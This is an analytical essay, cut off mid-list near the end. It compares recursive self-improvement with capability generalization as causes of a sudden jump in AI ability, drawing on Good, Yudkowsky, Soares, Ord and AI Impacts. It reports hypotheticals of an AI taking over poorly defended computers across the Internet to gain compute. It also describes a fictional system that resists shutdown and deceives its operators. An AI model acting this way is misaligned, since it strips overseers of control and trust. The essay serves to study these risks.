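# Capability Generalization or Self-Modification: Two Accounts of What Would Cause a Sudden Jump in AI Capability

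## What a sudden jump in capability means and what could cause one

Researchers use the word takeoff for the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Many expect steady progress, though perhaps fast. Others expect a sudden jump, and they have offered two main accounts of what would cause it. In the older account, which the mathematician I. J. Good sketched in 1965 and Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) developed further, a system improves its own design and each improvement helps it find the next. In the newer account, from *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares expects ordinary training to give some system abilities so general that they carry over to fields in which it never practised.

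Whether AI capability rises gradually or jumps affects how much warning people would get. The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes both cases. If AI passes through every intermediate level, people can test systems slightly below human ability, see how they respond and involve governments. If one system skips those levels, its makers need every safety measure ready beforehand, with no chance for trial and error.

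### Fast is different from discontinuous

A discontinuity is a gain in capability much larger than the preceding trend would predict over the same time. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the old rate would have produced the same gain. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) In 2007, for example, ratings of chess programs jumped by a bit over five years of progress at the earlier rate. Other technologies have had much larger jumps, and AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at previous rates on at least one measure of interest.

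The speed of progress is separate from its suddenness. Suppose two laboratories score their best systems on a scale that starts at 1. The first laboratory's score doubles every four months. The second's doubles once a year, except that in the third year a single release multiplies it by 32 on top of the usual doubling.

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
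| Doubles every four months | 1 | 8 | 64 | 512 |
| Doubles every year, with one leap in year three | 1 | 2 | 4 | 256 |

The first laboratory finishes ahead, but its record contains no discontinuity, because anyone could have predicted its third-year score by extending the trend from its first year. The second laboratory progressed slowly for two years, and its trend pointed to a score of 8 at the end of the third. It reached 256, which is 32 times higher. Since 32 is five doublings, that one release delivered five years of progress.

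Writers on takeoff have often treated the two ideas as one. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) classified takeoffs by duration, with a fast one taking minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who leans towards a gradual path, used world economic output instead. As Astral Codex Ten reports his view, world output will complete a doubling within four years before it first completes one within a single year. Output now takes about 25 years to double, so even in this "slow" takeoff the economy would grow roughly six times as fast as it does today.

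*"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* also objects to the label because very powerful systems may arrive sooner on the gradual view than on the sudden view. On the gradual view, AI speeds up AI research all the way along, while on the sudden view nobody seriously applies AI to AI research until near the end. The post recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead. Others speak of "continuous" and "discontinuous" progress, as *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* describes. In this usage, a takeoff is continuous if a slightly weaker stage precedes each stage, however quickly the stages follow one another. Christiano expects AI that can push economic growth to 50 percent a year before AI that can push it to 100 percent. He guesses that years will separate the two, but the definition doesn't specify the length of the gap.

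Whether a step looks like a jump can also depend on the scale used to measure it. The ratings of chess programs have risen in roughly a straight line. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, points out that a chess rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio between two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. On that measure, the same programs have improved exponentially. No choice of scale is neutral. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* calculates the average earlier rate of progress for each point in a historical record, generally on either a linear or an exponential trend, and the researchers use judgment to decide which trend to extend.

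People's reactions are a poor guide too. Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year, though people can measure it only vaguely. A minor journal reports progress on some test in the year it goes from 5 to 15, but all of society changes in the year it goes from 66 to 200, even though the growth rate is the same.

A feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up the making of still better AI, is a borderline case of a sudden jump. AI Impacts says that such a loop "would not strictly be a discontinuity", because each step comes only a little faster than the last, but grants that it could look much like one to the people living through it. The Forethought essay retells a 1985 example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and AI takes over the research that keeps it doubling. After the first doubling the AI researchers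 run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months. The times add up to no more than four years, when the calculated speed becomes infinite. A physical limit would stop a real process earlier, but until then it would go through every doubling, however abrupt the last few might seem. Real loops also advance in steps, since designing and training a successor can take months or years.

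### How a present-day model comes about

Today's chatbots run on neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. People choose the architecture (the layout of the calculations that use the weights), the training data, the amount of computing power (compute), and a measure of error. An automatic procedure called gradient descent then adjusts the weights to reduce that error.

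For a language model it works like this. The training program feeds a stretch of text into the network, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The program compares those probabilities with the word that really comes next and calculates the error. It then works out, for each weight, how the error would change if that weight were slightly larger, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. In symbols,

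w_new = w_old − η × (∂L/∂w),

where w is a weight, L is the error, ∂L/∂w is the slope of the error with respect to that weight, and η is a small step size. If the slope is 2 and the step size 0.001, the weight drops by 0.002. The program repeats this over enormous amounts of text. In later rounds developers reward answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, and gradient descent adjusts the weights again. Usually the developers then freeze the weights and release the model.

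An outer optimizer is a process that shapes a system from outside. Gradient descent is one, and so is natural selection, which shaped the human brain. They keep whatever lowers the error or leaves more offspring, and nobody has to specify the skills that do so. This is why developers often learn what a new model can do only by testing it.

Developers usually wrap a released model in a program, called a harness or scaffold, that supplies instructions and tools, stores notes and runs the model in a loop. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) treats a self-improving system as a pair (W, C), where W is the frozen weights and C is the changeable code around them. As an everyday example, the paper cites Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Inspect includes an agent that reasons about a task, writes and runs a command or Python code in an isolated environment,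 reads the result and repeats the process.

### What a system could change about itself

Self-modification means that a system changes its own code, weights, training data or surrounding program. Recursive self-improvement is narrower in that the change must make the system better at making further improvements to itself or its successors. For example, an agent that writes itself a reminder has modified itself, but it may be no better at writing the next one. Recursive self-improvement is also broader than self-modification because it includes building an entirely new system. Ord uses the term more broadly still, to include cases where people do almost all of the work.

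Recent surveys sort the methods by what changes. For example, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) separates updates to the model from updates to its prompts, memory and tools. The list below runs from the least to the most radical change, though a more radical change does not necessarily add more ability.

1. Its context and notes. The context is the text that a model has in front of it while it works, and an agent can also keep notes from one task to the next. Long tasks overfill the context, so something has to shorten it. A method that goes by the name ACON, one of those in the catalogue of *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), compares runs that succeeded with the full record against runs that failed with a shortened one, and rewrites the guidelines for shortening.

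2. Its own training data. A system can produce examples, or grades for its own answers, on which a training program then runs gradient descent. The gain lasts, because it ends up in the weights. The quality of the material that the system produces sets the limit, as *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) notes.

3. The program around it. A system can rewrite its harness. AIDE², also in the catalogue of *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, rewrites the code of an AI research agent and keeps the versions that do better research within a fixed budget.

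4. The training code of its successor. A system can help to write the program that trains the next model. The Forethought essay distinguishes two benefits: a more efficient training run delivers the next model sooner, and a better one makes that model more capable. The system that did the work stays as it was.

5. Its own weights or architecture. Here the system would redesign the network or set its numbers directly, where a system that writes its own training data leaves the adjusting to gradient descent. According to *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, frozen weights plausibly impose a final ceiling, and unlimited improvement would need changes to the weights or architecture, along with better tests of what counts as an improvement. The paper also warns against taking frozen weights as proof that improvement will level off.

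Other lists are broader, such as the one in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin, 2018), which includes the hardware a system runs on and the goals it pursues.

When older stories have an AI "rewriting its own code", they mean something near the bottom of this list. Today the phrase most literally describes an agent editing its harness, the program around the model, because that is the code it can most easily open and change. Those edits give the agent better tools and instructions but leave the network as it was. *Hard Takeoff* speaks of "an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms", which suits a program whose thinking lies in readable source code. A present-day model has short source code, and its skills lie in its weights. The closest modern equivalents are therefore a system that changes its own weights or architecture and one that rewrites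 its successor's training code. Besides access to its own algorithms, Yudkowsky's AI would need to know AI theory well enough to rewrite a standard textbook on the subject.

One reader of the post commented that a real AI's mind would consist mostly of learned coefficients and connections, so an AI might build a better successor and still fail to improve itself. Another answered that if an AI can write a better AI, it doesn't matter whether this is called "self-improvement".

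### The two accounts

Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Yudkowsky explained the growth by comparing two investors. One holds a bond and earns a constant return (y = mt). The other uses the returns to buy more bonds, so growth depends on what has already accumulated (dy/dt = my), which gives the exponential curve y = e^(mt). So far, human brains of a fixed design have done all the research, but an AI that improves its own thinking would be like the second investor. Yudkowsky expected such a loop either to peter out quickly or to "go FOOM", his term for runaway growth, and thought moderate growth very unlikely. In the classic version, the loop starts from a seed AI, a small program designed to take over the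 work of improving itself. Yudkowsky named other possible sources of a break, including a sudden gain in computing power, but called recursive self-improvement the biggest. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* quotes his 2008 forecast of "a fast, local increase in capability", where "local" means that one project would pull away from everyone else.

Soares expects the jump to come from training. He thinks some team will end up with a system that works well enough, far enough outside its training, to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without specific training for its most skilled feats. This is capability generalization, in which skills learned in training work in domains the training did not cover. His precedent is humans, who reached the Moon although evolution never selected them for rocket engineering. He calls the moment the "sharp left turn" because he expects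 the system's alignment, the fit between what it pursues and what its makers intended, to fall behind its abilities. In a footnote, he distinguishes this from the older account, writing, "I'm not talking about recursive self-improvement." He allows that self-improvement is one way to take the turn, but observes that humans outstripped the other animals without understanding or controlling their own minds well enough to improve them recursively.

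Good and Yudkowsky's account requires that whatever does the improving also improves, and that each gain makes possible enough further gains to keep the process going. In Soares's account, gradient descent can stay exactly as people wrote it, and the jump has to come from what it finds. Yudkowsky expected a break with past trends because the researcher would start to improve along with the research. If Soares no longer assumes this, either something else explains the break, or he has given up, without saying so, a premise that the expectation of a sudden jump depended on.

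## The view that self-modification causes the jump

### Good's argument and the premise it needs

I. J. Good made the case briefly in his 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He wrote that once a machine could design machines better than people can, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and people would never need to invent anything else.

The conclusion needs a further premise about the size of the steps. Suppose each machine can design a better one, but each gain is half as large as the one before. If the first machine scores 1 and its successor 1.5, the next scores 1.75 and the one after that 1.875. The scores keep rising but never reach 2. The philosopher David Chalmers later stated the missing premise as the "proportionality thesis": among systems of a certain class, a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the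 intelligence of the systems they can design. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes Chalmers and makes it the central question how much extra thinking ability a system gains by working on better algorithms, faster computers or more computers.

### How a loop changes growth

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, sorts the causes behind any piece of problem-solving into five levels. Someone who designs a bridge (the object level) uses knowledge of gravity (the knowledge level). People gained that knowledge through science, which is knowledge about how to gain knowledge (the metaknowledge level). Scientists think with brains whose inner workings they cannot see (the cognitive level), and natural selection built those brains (the metacognitive level).

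Suppose an AI is asked to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. It can treat this as an ordinary programming problem, like writing a chess program. But if its own memory runs on the old algorithm, it could install the new one in itself and then do all its work, including its programming, with a better memory. The AI would be improving its own mind, as natural selection improved the human brain. Some of Yudkowsky's critics objected that humanity already improves itself. He replied that farming feeds more inventors and science gives them better methods, but neither rewrites the brain.

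He divides the past into two long periods. In the first, natural selection, at roughly constant strength, improved brains at a steady or slightly accelerating rate. In the second, brains that hardly changed produced knowledge and technology at an exponential rate or slightly faster. A self-improving AI would improve the optimizer itself, so we can't use either trend to predict how fast it would progress.

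Without self-modification, a system's output depends on elapsed time, y = f(t). Yudkowsky's shorthand for self-modification is dy/dt = f(y), in which the rate of growth depends on the level already reached. Reinvesting the interest on a bond is the case f(y) = my, where m is the interest rate. If f(y) = y^p, the exponent p sets the strength of the feedback. With p = 1, doubling the system's ability doubles its rate of improvement. With p = 0.5, the same doubling raises the rate by only 41 percent, and with p = 2 it quadruples the rate.

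Start from y = 1 at t = 0, move the y terms to one side (y^(−p) dy = dt) and integrate. For any p other than 1, the result is

y = [1 + (1 − p)t]^(1/(1 − p)),

and for p = 1 it is y = e^t.

| p | Solution | t = 0.5 | t = 0.9 | t = 0.99 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.24 | 36 |
| 1 | e^t | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 | 22,026 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 2 | 10 | 100 | no value: infinite at t = 1 |

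With p = 0.5, growth is quadratic and each doubling takes longer than the last. With p = 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. With p = 2, the curve passes every finite level before t = 1. Whether a loop leads to an explosion therefore depends on the exponent. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could describe a real self-improving AI by solving equations like these. He used them to explain why he didn't expect past trends to continue.

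### Peter out or explode

Yudkowsky nevertheless expected one of two extremes. One of his examples of petering out is an optimizing compiler, which translates source code into fast machine code. If it compiles its own source, it might run 50 percent faster, but a second pass gains nothing because the faster compiler still produces the same code. Another is EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built to discover rules of thumb. It could also revise the rules it used to find them, and it made some useful changes to itself before stalling. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, another 2008 exchange, Yudkowsky agreed that most AIs would not take off, since a loop can stay stuck indefinitely if its output is flat or bounded.

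At the other extreme, each improvement makes several more possible. Yudkowsky thinks a takeoff could fall in between, at a pace people would find gradual, only if returns diminished at exactly the right rate through every sudden insight and change of hardware, while the loop amplified each irregularity. He calls this narrow path the "soft-takeoff keyhole". One reader objected that if nobody can calculate a takeoff's course, nobody can rule out one that lasts six months. Yudkowsky replied that predicting an asteroid's exact path is harder than estimating the size of the gap it must pass through to hit Earth.

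The equation gives a rough check on how narrow the gap is. Under dy/dt = y^p, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the time needed for ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain, depends only on p.

| p | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 75 years |
| 0.9 | 1.07 times | 14 years |
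| 1 | the same | 10 years |
| 1.1 | 0.93 times | 7.5 years |
| 2 | half | 2 years |

The Forethought essay notes that economists call exactly exponential growth a "knife-edge" because it needs an exponent of exactly 1. But growth can feel gradual without that precision, since any exponent between 0.9 and 1.1 spreads the thousandfold gain over roughly 7 to 14 years. That interval is still a small part of the possible range, so Yudkowsky's claim is reasonable as a judgement about odds, provided that the true exponent could fall anywhere in the range. His case would be weaker if something about research kept the exponent near 1.

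Whether growth becomes infinite in finite time also depends on the form of the equation. If dy/dt = y log y, growth outpaces every exponential but never becomes infinite in finite time. Starting from y = 2, the level is about 6.6 at t = 1, 168 at t = 2 and over a million at t = 3. In Ord's example of how this might arise, y is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution rises slightly as colleagues' discoveries spill over.

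Yudkowsky's main evidence that the loop would explode instead of petering out comes from evolution. Natural selection searches without insight, yet its progress towards better brains did not slow on the way to humans. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times. He argues that if blind search met no barrier before the human level, an intelligent designer has no particular reason to meet one there. He grants that insightful design could hit diminishing returns where evolution did not, but he finds this possibility contrived.

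This is weak evidence for a law of growth. In a 2013 footnote to the same comparison, Yudkowsky called it "incredibly oversimplified" and worried that biologists may single out *Homo erectus* because it is distant enough in time to have its own name, regardless of its mental ability. The fossil record also stops at the human level, while the forecast is about intelligence above that level.

### Criticality

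The same question can be expressed using k, the average number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. At k = 0.9, one improvement leads to 0.9 more, which lead to 0.81 more, and so on. The total, including the first, is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the improvements eventually stop. At k = 1.1, each round is a tenth larger than the one before. The tenth round after the first improvement brings about 2.6 improvements, the fiftieth brings about 117, and the growth continues as long as k stays at 1.1. John von Neumann similarly suggested that machines that build machines have a critical size, above which each could produce others more complex than itself.

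Yudkowsky took k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to. He describes the first human-made chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. Enrico Fermi's team piled up uranium and graphite bricks, and each added layer raised k by giving neutrons more chances to split atoms. The team then drew out a neutron-absorbing rod in stages. At first the neutron level rose after each pull and then levelled off. After one more pull of twelve inches, it kept rising, as Fermi had predicted. With k at 1.0006, the level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down twenty-eight minutes later, enough time for fourteen doublings, or a rise of about 16,000 times.

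The physics was the same on both sides of k = 1. Anyone who had only extended the earlier readings would have expected the neutron level to settle again. Fermi understood neutrons and uranium well enough to know it would not, but Yudkowsky says that nobody understands thinking well enough to calculate k for an AI. He adds that an AI pursuing improvement, unlike the uranium in the pile, might work around whatever was holding it back.

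The Chicago reaction grew slowly because 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerge late. Without those delayed neutrons, k would have been 0.9946. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the reaction rate would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky therefore reserves "intelligence explosion" for an AI that can reinvest its gains quickly, without first building new chip factories.

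He describes two other outcomes. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 and an amount of work w returns only log w. If w is 1,000, the return is 6.908. Reinvesting it raises the return to 6.915, and the next round adds less than 0.00001. AIs as able as von Neumann might then exist but cost more than they are worth. In the "intelligence combustion", which he associates with the economist Robin Hanson, k is slightly above 1. AIs join the world economy and speed up its growth gradually, though Hanson forecasts that the economy will eventually take between a month and a year to double.

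### Why the break comes when AI can do AI theory

A new AI would be too weak to get the loop going by itself. Left alone, it would stall as EURISKO did. Its programmers would have to use their own knowledge to improve it, and as long as they do most of the work, progress depends on human brains, which stay the same. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky expects the jump to come when the AI understands AI theory as well as human researchers do.

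A system that can edit its source code without knowing what makes a mind work will run out of improvements after finding a few easy ones. Insight also changes how much a system gains from more effort. Yudkowsky compares the chess computer Deep Blue, which searched through possible moves, with Garry Kasparov, who had learned the patterns of the game. Search programs usually need exponentially more computing power for steady gains in rating, while people seem to gain rating roughly in proportion to study. An AI that understood AI theory could search for better designs the way Kasparov searched for moves. It would also have taken over the last job that people were doing in the improvement process. Yudkowsky guesses that this ability would appear at about the time the system could handle whatever humans handle, but he calls the guess untrustworthy.

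*Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, from the same week in 2008, describes what Yudkowsky thought could and could not happen. The loop might start early, with programmers who had only partial insight creating a mind that was duller than they were but much faster. Once its k passed 1, it would climb to the level of a very smart human, figure out how intelligence works, and only then grow extremely fast. Programmers might also smoothly improve a system that was bad at modifying itself until it reached average human ability. Yudkowsky thought this less likely and would have counted it somewhat against his view. Programmers with deep insight might build an AI that made only changes it could verify, which would slow it down.

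He ruled out a system that improves itself from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stops. He also ruled out a system that its programmers push past the smartest humans and that keeps improving smoothly without ever understanding its own workings. He did not expect a large population of specialized AIs that improve only collectively. Because the account excludes these outcomes, a long, smooth, human-driven climb to well beyond human ability would be strong evidence against it.

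### What a sudden bonanza of computing power adds

An AI might also get past k = 1 without any new insight. Yudkowsky imagines one running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the changes to itself it has already planned. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the Internet, or earns enough money to rent a large cluster. He supposes that ten thousand times the computing power might speed up its work only tenfold, which would still cut the fifty years to five.

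If a program spread to ten thousand times as much hardware, every later improvement to its code would also run on that hardware, so each would do more to bring about the next. Yudkowsky compares this to adding uranium to a pile, which leaves the reaction the same but raises k, the average number of fissions that each fission causes. If k for improvements rose from 0.9 to 1.1, a chain that would have ended after about ten improvements would keep growing instead. Hominid brains took about five million years to grow fivefold, whereas a program might spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

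He sets two limits on this. First, extra hardware does little for a bad algorithm. He would not fear Cyc, a vast hand-built collection of common-sense facts, even on a computer the size of the Moon. Second, the AI must start out with much less hardware than it could get. He says a system could progress smoothly if it already used huge amounts of the available hardware, or if it gained little from more. The argument therefore applies best to a small, cleverly designed program on modest machines, and less well to a model that already needs much of the world's best hardware.

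### What the account needs: access, understanding and skill

For self-modification to cause a sudden jump, a system needs access to its own design, an understanding of that design, and a special skill at designing AI. The returns on reinvested intelligence must also not fall too fast.

Seed AI is a plan to design a system that meets the first two conditions from the start. The programmers write a small system in code that it can read, divide it into parts with known purposes, and give it the means to replace those parts. According to a LessWrong reference page, also titled *Recursive Self-Improvement*, neural networks and hand-coded projects such as Cyc would have more difficulty improving themselves because they weren't designed for it. When Yudkowsky published the idea, one reader objected that nobody can swap parts of a running program without breaking it. Others pointed out that telephone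 switches and network routers already accept replacement parts while they run.

A system's access to its own workings depends mostly on how people build it and what they let it change. A neural network's weights are files on a computer, and a developer can give a program permission to change them. Humans lack this access. Even someone who could edit the genes that shape the brain would have to wait about eighteen years for each generation to grow up, and Yudkowsky did not count that as the kind of loop he meant.

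Understanding is harder to provide. A network can have access to billions of its own weights without knowing which changes would help, because no person chose each weight for a purpose that the network could look up. If the condition is that an AI must understand what each of its weights does, today's networks fail it. But the looser definition of self-improvement that Yudkowsky used in 2013 also includes building a successor and earning money to buy more server time. Under that definition, an AI could meet the condition as human researchers do, by knowing how to train a better network without knowing what each weight contributes. It would have to wait for each successor to be trained, which would make each round of improvement longer.

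This special skill is sometimes called a "codic cortex". Yudkowsky compares a person writing code to someone with no visual cortex painting a picture pixel by pixel. Human brains have regions for sight but none for programs, while an AI could have a faculty that perceives code as directly as people perceive shapes. An AI weaker than its makers in most respects might then surpass them at programming, the one skill that matters for the self-improvement loop.

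One reader answered that painters have to learn their craft too, and that acquired skill matters more than a dedicated sense. A deeper difficulty comes from Yudkowsky's own argument that humanlike performance in a demanding field such as biology research would need a whole mind, able to learn many other jobs, just as an economy that can make toasters can presumably make dishwashers. AI research seems to be such a field. A codic cortex could speed up the programming, but the system would still need general judgement about what to try. The account doesn't require the AI to have a special gift for programming, however. Without one, the self-improvement loop starts when the AI's general ability catches up with that of its researchers, which is about where Yudkowsky puts the main break anyway.

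### Returns on reinvested intelligence

The account depends most on whether the returns to self-modification hold up, and the early record looks bad for it. Hall (2007) recalls in *Self-improving AI* that the 1956 Dartmouth conference, a founding event of the field, proposed self-improvement as a topic for study, and that half a century of attempts at open-ended self-improvement had failed. Critics called the hope the "bootstrap fallacy". These failures are weaker evidence about stronger systems, though, because Yudkowsky's account also predicts that a program much less able than its makers will stall. They therefore don't show whether he or his critics are right.

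Other critics look for theoretical limits on self-improvement. *Why AI may not foom*, a LessWrong discussion, includes the argument that a program running at 25 percent efficiency can double its efficiency only twice. That is right for a fixed task, but an AI might gain most by becoming able to do new tasks. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, surveys self-improving programs and analyses the limits that computation places on them. Yudkowsky discussed a proof of one such limit in 2013. If a system improves only when the shortest program that could produce it gets longer, then an isolated system can improve only as fast as the logarithm of time. He accepts the proof but rejects the definition, because a system could invent powerful technology without that program getting longer.

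Critics also complain that Yudkowsky assumed increasing returns when he chose his equations. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Hanson called it an open question which AIs would add a power to the growth equation. A contributor to *Why AI may not foom* called the schematic equations "horrifically bad". The 2008 posts are vulnerable to this criticism because they offer evolution's record as evidence and otherwise rely on intuition.

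By 2013 Yudkowsky had collected mixed evidence. Chess programs need exponentially more computing power for steady gains in rating, but better algorithms had contributed more than faster hardware. Deep Blue was rated around 2,700 on hardware that ran 11.8 billion operations a second, while a later program reached 3,202 on an ordinary computer with about a fifth of that speed. The number of scientific papers doubles about every twenty-seven years, yet he doubted that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He concluded that no single law governs returns, and that each case shows the returns on a particular kind of investment.

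Yudkowsky uses the history of computer chips to answer the charge that he assumes his conclusion. Human engineers working at a constant speed have doubled computing power about every eighteen months. If the engineers themselves ran on the chips, the doublings would speed up, as in Solomonoff's example. Yudkowsky doesn't trust that calculation in detail, but he expects some acceleration. A critic might say that chips will get harder to improve as fast as the engineers speed up. Yudkowsky answers that chips were getting harder to improve all along. If difficulty rose steeply enough to cancel out faster researchers, it should also have kept human engineers below exponential progress, but their progress was exponential. The critic would have to suppose that the difficulty jumps just when AIs start doing the research. Yudkowsky grants that it could jump later, after a large gain.

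His extreme case is a mind a million times faster than a human one. It would do a year's thinking in thirty-one seconds, and in about twenty-one hours it would have as much time to think as passed between Socrates' birth and Alan Turing's death. He asks whether anyone would still expect it to need eighteen months to design the next generation of chips.

The reply has a gap. Each engineer may have thought at a constant speed, but Intel kept adding engineers and money, so the exponential trend also reflects exponentially growing effort. A growth model that Forethought takes from economics separates the two:

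dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, L is research labour, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ, at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, and β, above 0, accounts for new ideas becoming harder to find. If the workforce stays the same size, the exponent on A is below 1, and progress is slower than exponential. But if AIs do the research on a fixed amount of hardware C, the labour is L = C × A, because doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the hardware can run. The exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β, which corresponds to p in the earlier equations.

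Growth therefore explodes only if λ is greater than β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the exponent is 1.2 and each doubling takes less time than the last. With the values swapped, the exponent is 0.8 and each doubling takes longer. Both cases have the same loop, so the loop's existence doesn't determine whether growth explodes.

In this model, if the workforce grows steadily, A grows λ/β times as fast as the workforce. Yudkowsky notes that computing power doubled in less time than Intel's investment did. If the model fits chips, λ is therefore greater than β, and his conclusion still holds after the correction. Science as a whole may be different. Yudkowsky half-suspects that exponentially growing effort there has produced only constant yearly progress, which in the model would make β much greater than λ. Neither result necessarily applies to AI research. Ord also points out that the model describes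 an "efficiency explosion", in which the same hardware runs more and more researchers of unchanged ability, so it leaves out the smarter machines that Good had in mind.

Yudkowsky presented the returns as an open problem and proposed that each side write down the curve it believed in, so that historical data could rule out some of the curves.

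## The view that generalization causes the jump

Soares's account contains no improvement loop, so it depends on what ordinary training finds, not on how quickly the returns to reinvested intelligence fall. Soares published it on 15 June 2022, in a post he wrote with help from Rob Bensinger, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Soares wasn't "terribly happy" with the text but thought it better than nothing.

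The post is mainly about alignment. Soares argues that a system's capabilities will generalize further than its alignment, and that almost nobody was working on the resulting problem. The sudden gain in capability is a premise of that argument, which may be why he defends it less fully than a reader interested in takeoff would like.

Soares thinks the AI that takes the turn could threaten the whole world more or less by itself. In the footnote where he sets recursive self-improvement aside, he says he means something more like "intelligence that is general enough to be dangerous", which humans have and chimpanzees lack. Three days earlier, in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, Soares and Bensinger had acknowledged that people might build a very dangerous AI before it did much self-improvement.

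### The attractor well

In mathematics, an attractor is a state that a process settles into from many different starting points. A marble released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom. Soares thinks something similar happens to minds in training, writing that "good capabilities form something like an attractor well".

He starts from the idea that many training tasks teach the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking. Suppose a developer trains one network on bridge designs, detective stories and faulty computer programs. These tasks share almost no facts, but in all of them the network makes fewer errors if it drops guesses that the evidence contradicts and works out the effects of a change before proposing it. Gradient descent therefore strengthens those habits on every task, but strengthens knowledge of steel only on the bridge designs.

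Soares also thinks these lessons share a simple logical structure, much as many everyday facts follow the laws of arithmetic. Suppose four people tip their bags of apples onto a table and two people divide the pile equally. If the bags hold 3, 5, 2 and 6 apples, each person gets 8. If every bag can hold between one and ten apples, there are 10,000 possible combinations, and a learner could memorize the answer to each. But a learner who discovers addition and division needs only those two rules, and can also handle a bag of eleven.

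On this view, if developers train a system far enough, it will move towards the general method, because that method lowers the error on many tasks at once. Soares uses the same idea to explain how natural selection produced general intelligence without foresight. Even a small move towards the general method can bring a wide range of skills. Soares thinks humans are still quite poor reasoners in absolute terms, yet they outdo chimpanzees at an enormous variety of skills.

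Nothing comparable fixes the system's goals. Soares calls whatever the system is optimizing for a "free parameter" of the well. A route planner can find the shortest way to a hospital or to a casino, and a better search method won't change the destination. Similarly, a system could become much better at thinking without getting any closer to wanting what its makers want. Soares expects the outcome to be worse than that, because a system with almost any goal has reasons to resist restrictions its makers have trained into it.

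In a follow-up post, Soares answers the objection that if developers could judge every action correctly, each training step would teach the system a little about what to want as well as how to think, so alignment and ability should improve together. He attributes this objection, perhaps imperfectly, to Vivek Hebbar. Soares replies that it assumes all the gains in ability come from training. He expects many to come from elsewhere, since a huge share of what modern people can do comes from their culture and textbooks rather than their genes. A system might "snowball" in ability this way without becoming any better aligned.

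This reply supports his case about alignment but complicates his account of the jump. If he is right, training provides enough general ability to get started, and much of the later gain comes in some other way, which he doesn't describe in any detail.

### The OpenMind example

Soares illustrates the turn with a fictional team called OpenMind. The team trains its systems in many video games and simulated environments, where they learn to pursue goals that the operators describe in English. The team wants to be able to shut its systems down, so it trains them to let characters designated as operators remove them from a game. It trains them not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, to teach them to limit their impact. It also trains them on moral dilemmas, which they learn to answer as well as any other kind of question. From these results, the team concludes that alignment was easy.

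Then one of the systems takes the sharp left turn. Some of its training carries over to new domains, such as OpenMind's training against convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely. But the shutdown training fails, and the system begins to want to avoid being switched off. It will deceive its operators if that is useful.

Realistic expectations help a system reach nearly any goal, so a system that was learning to think better would probably acquire them even without being trained to. Allowing a shutdown helps with very few goals, because a system can't finish what it was doing once it's shut down. During training, the system might have learned only a simple habit, such as stopping when a certain character approaches. Soares expects a more capable system to have strong reasons to keep running, and expects those reasons to override the habit.

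The example illustrates the claim but is not evidence for it, since Soares invented both the team and the outcome. It also shows why the claim is hard to test in advance. Until the turn, OpenMind sees the same good behaviour it would see from an aligned system. Soares admits that people who doubt him now will probably go on doubting until it is too late, and says he doesn't find this convenient. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could AI passing certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn. He can't specify those levels and only hopes to recognize them when he sees them.

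### What has to be true

Soares's claim about goals could be wrong even if capability does jump. The jump itself requires four things:

1. **Shared structure.** The same patterns of thought must work across many domains, including domains that look unrelated.
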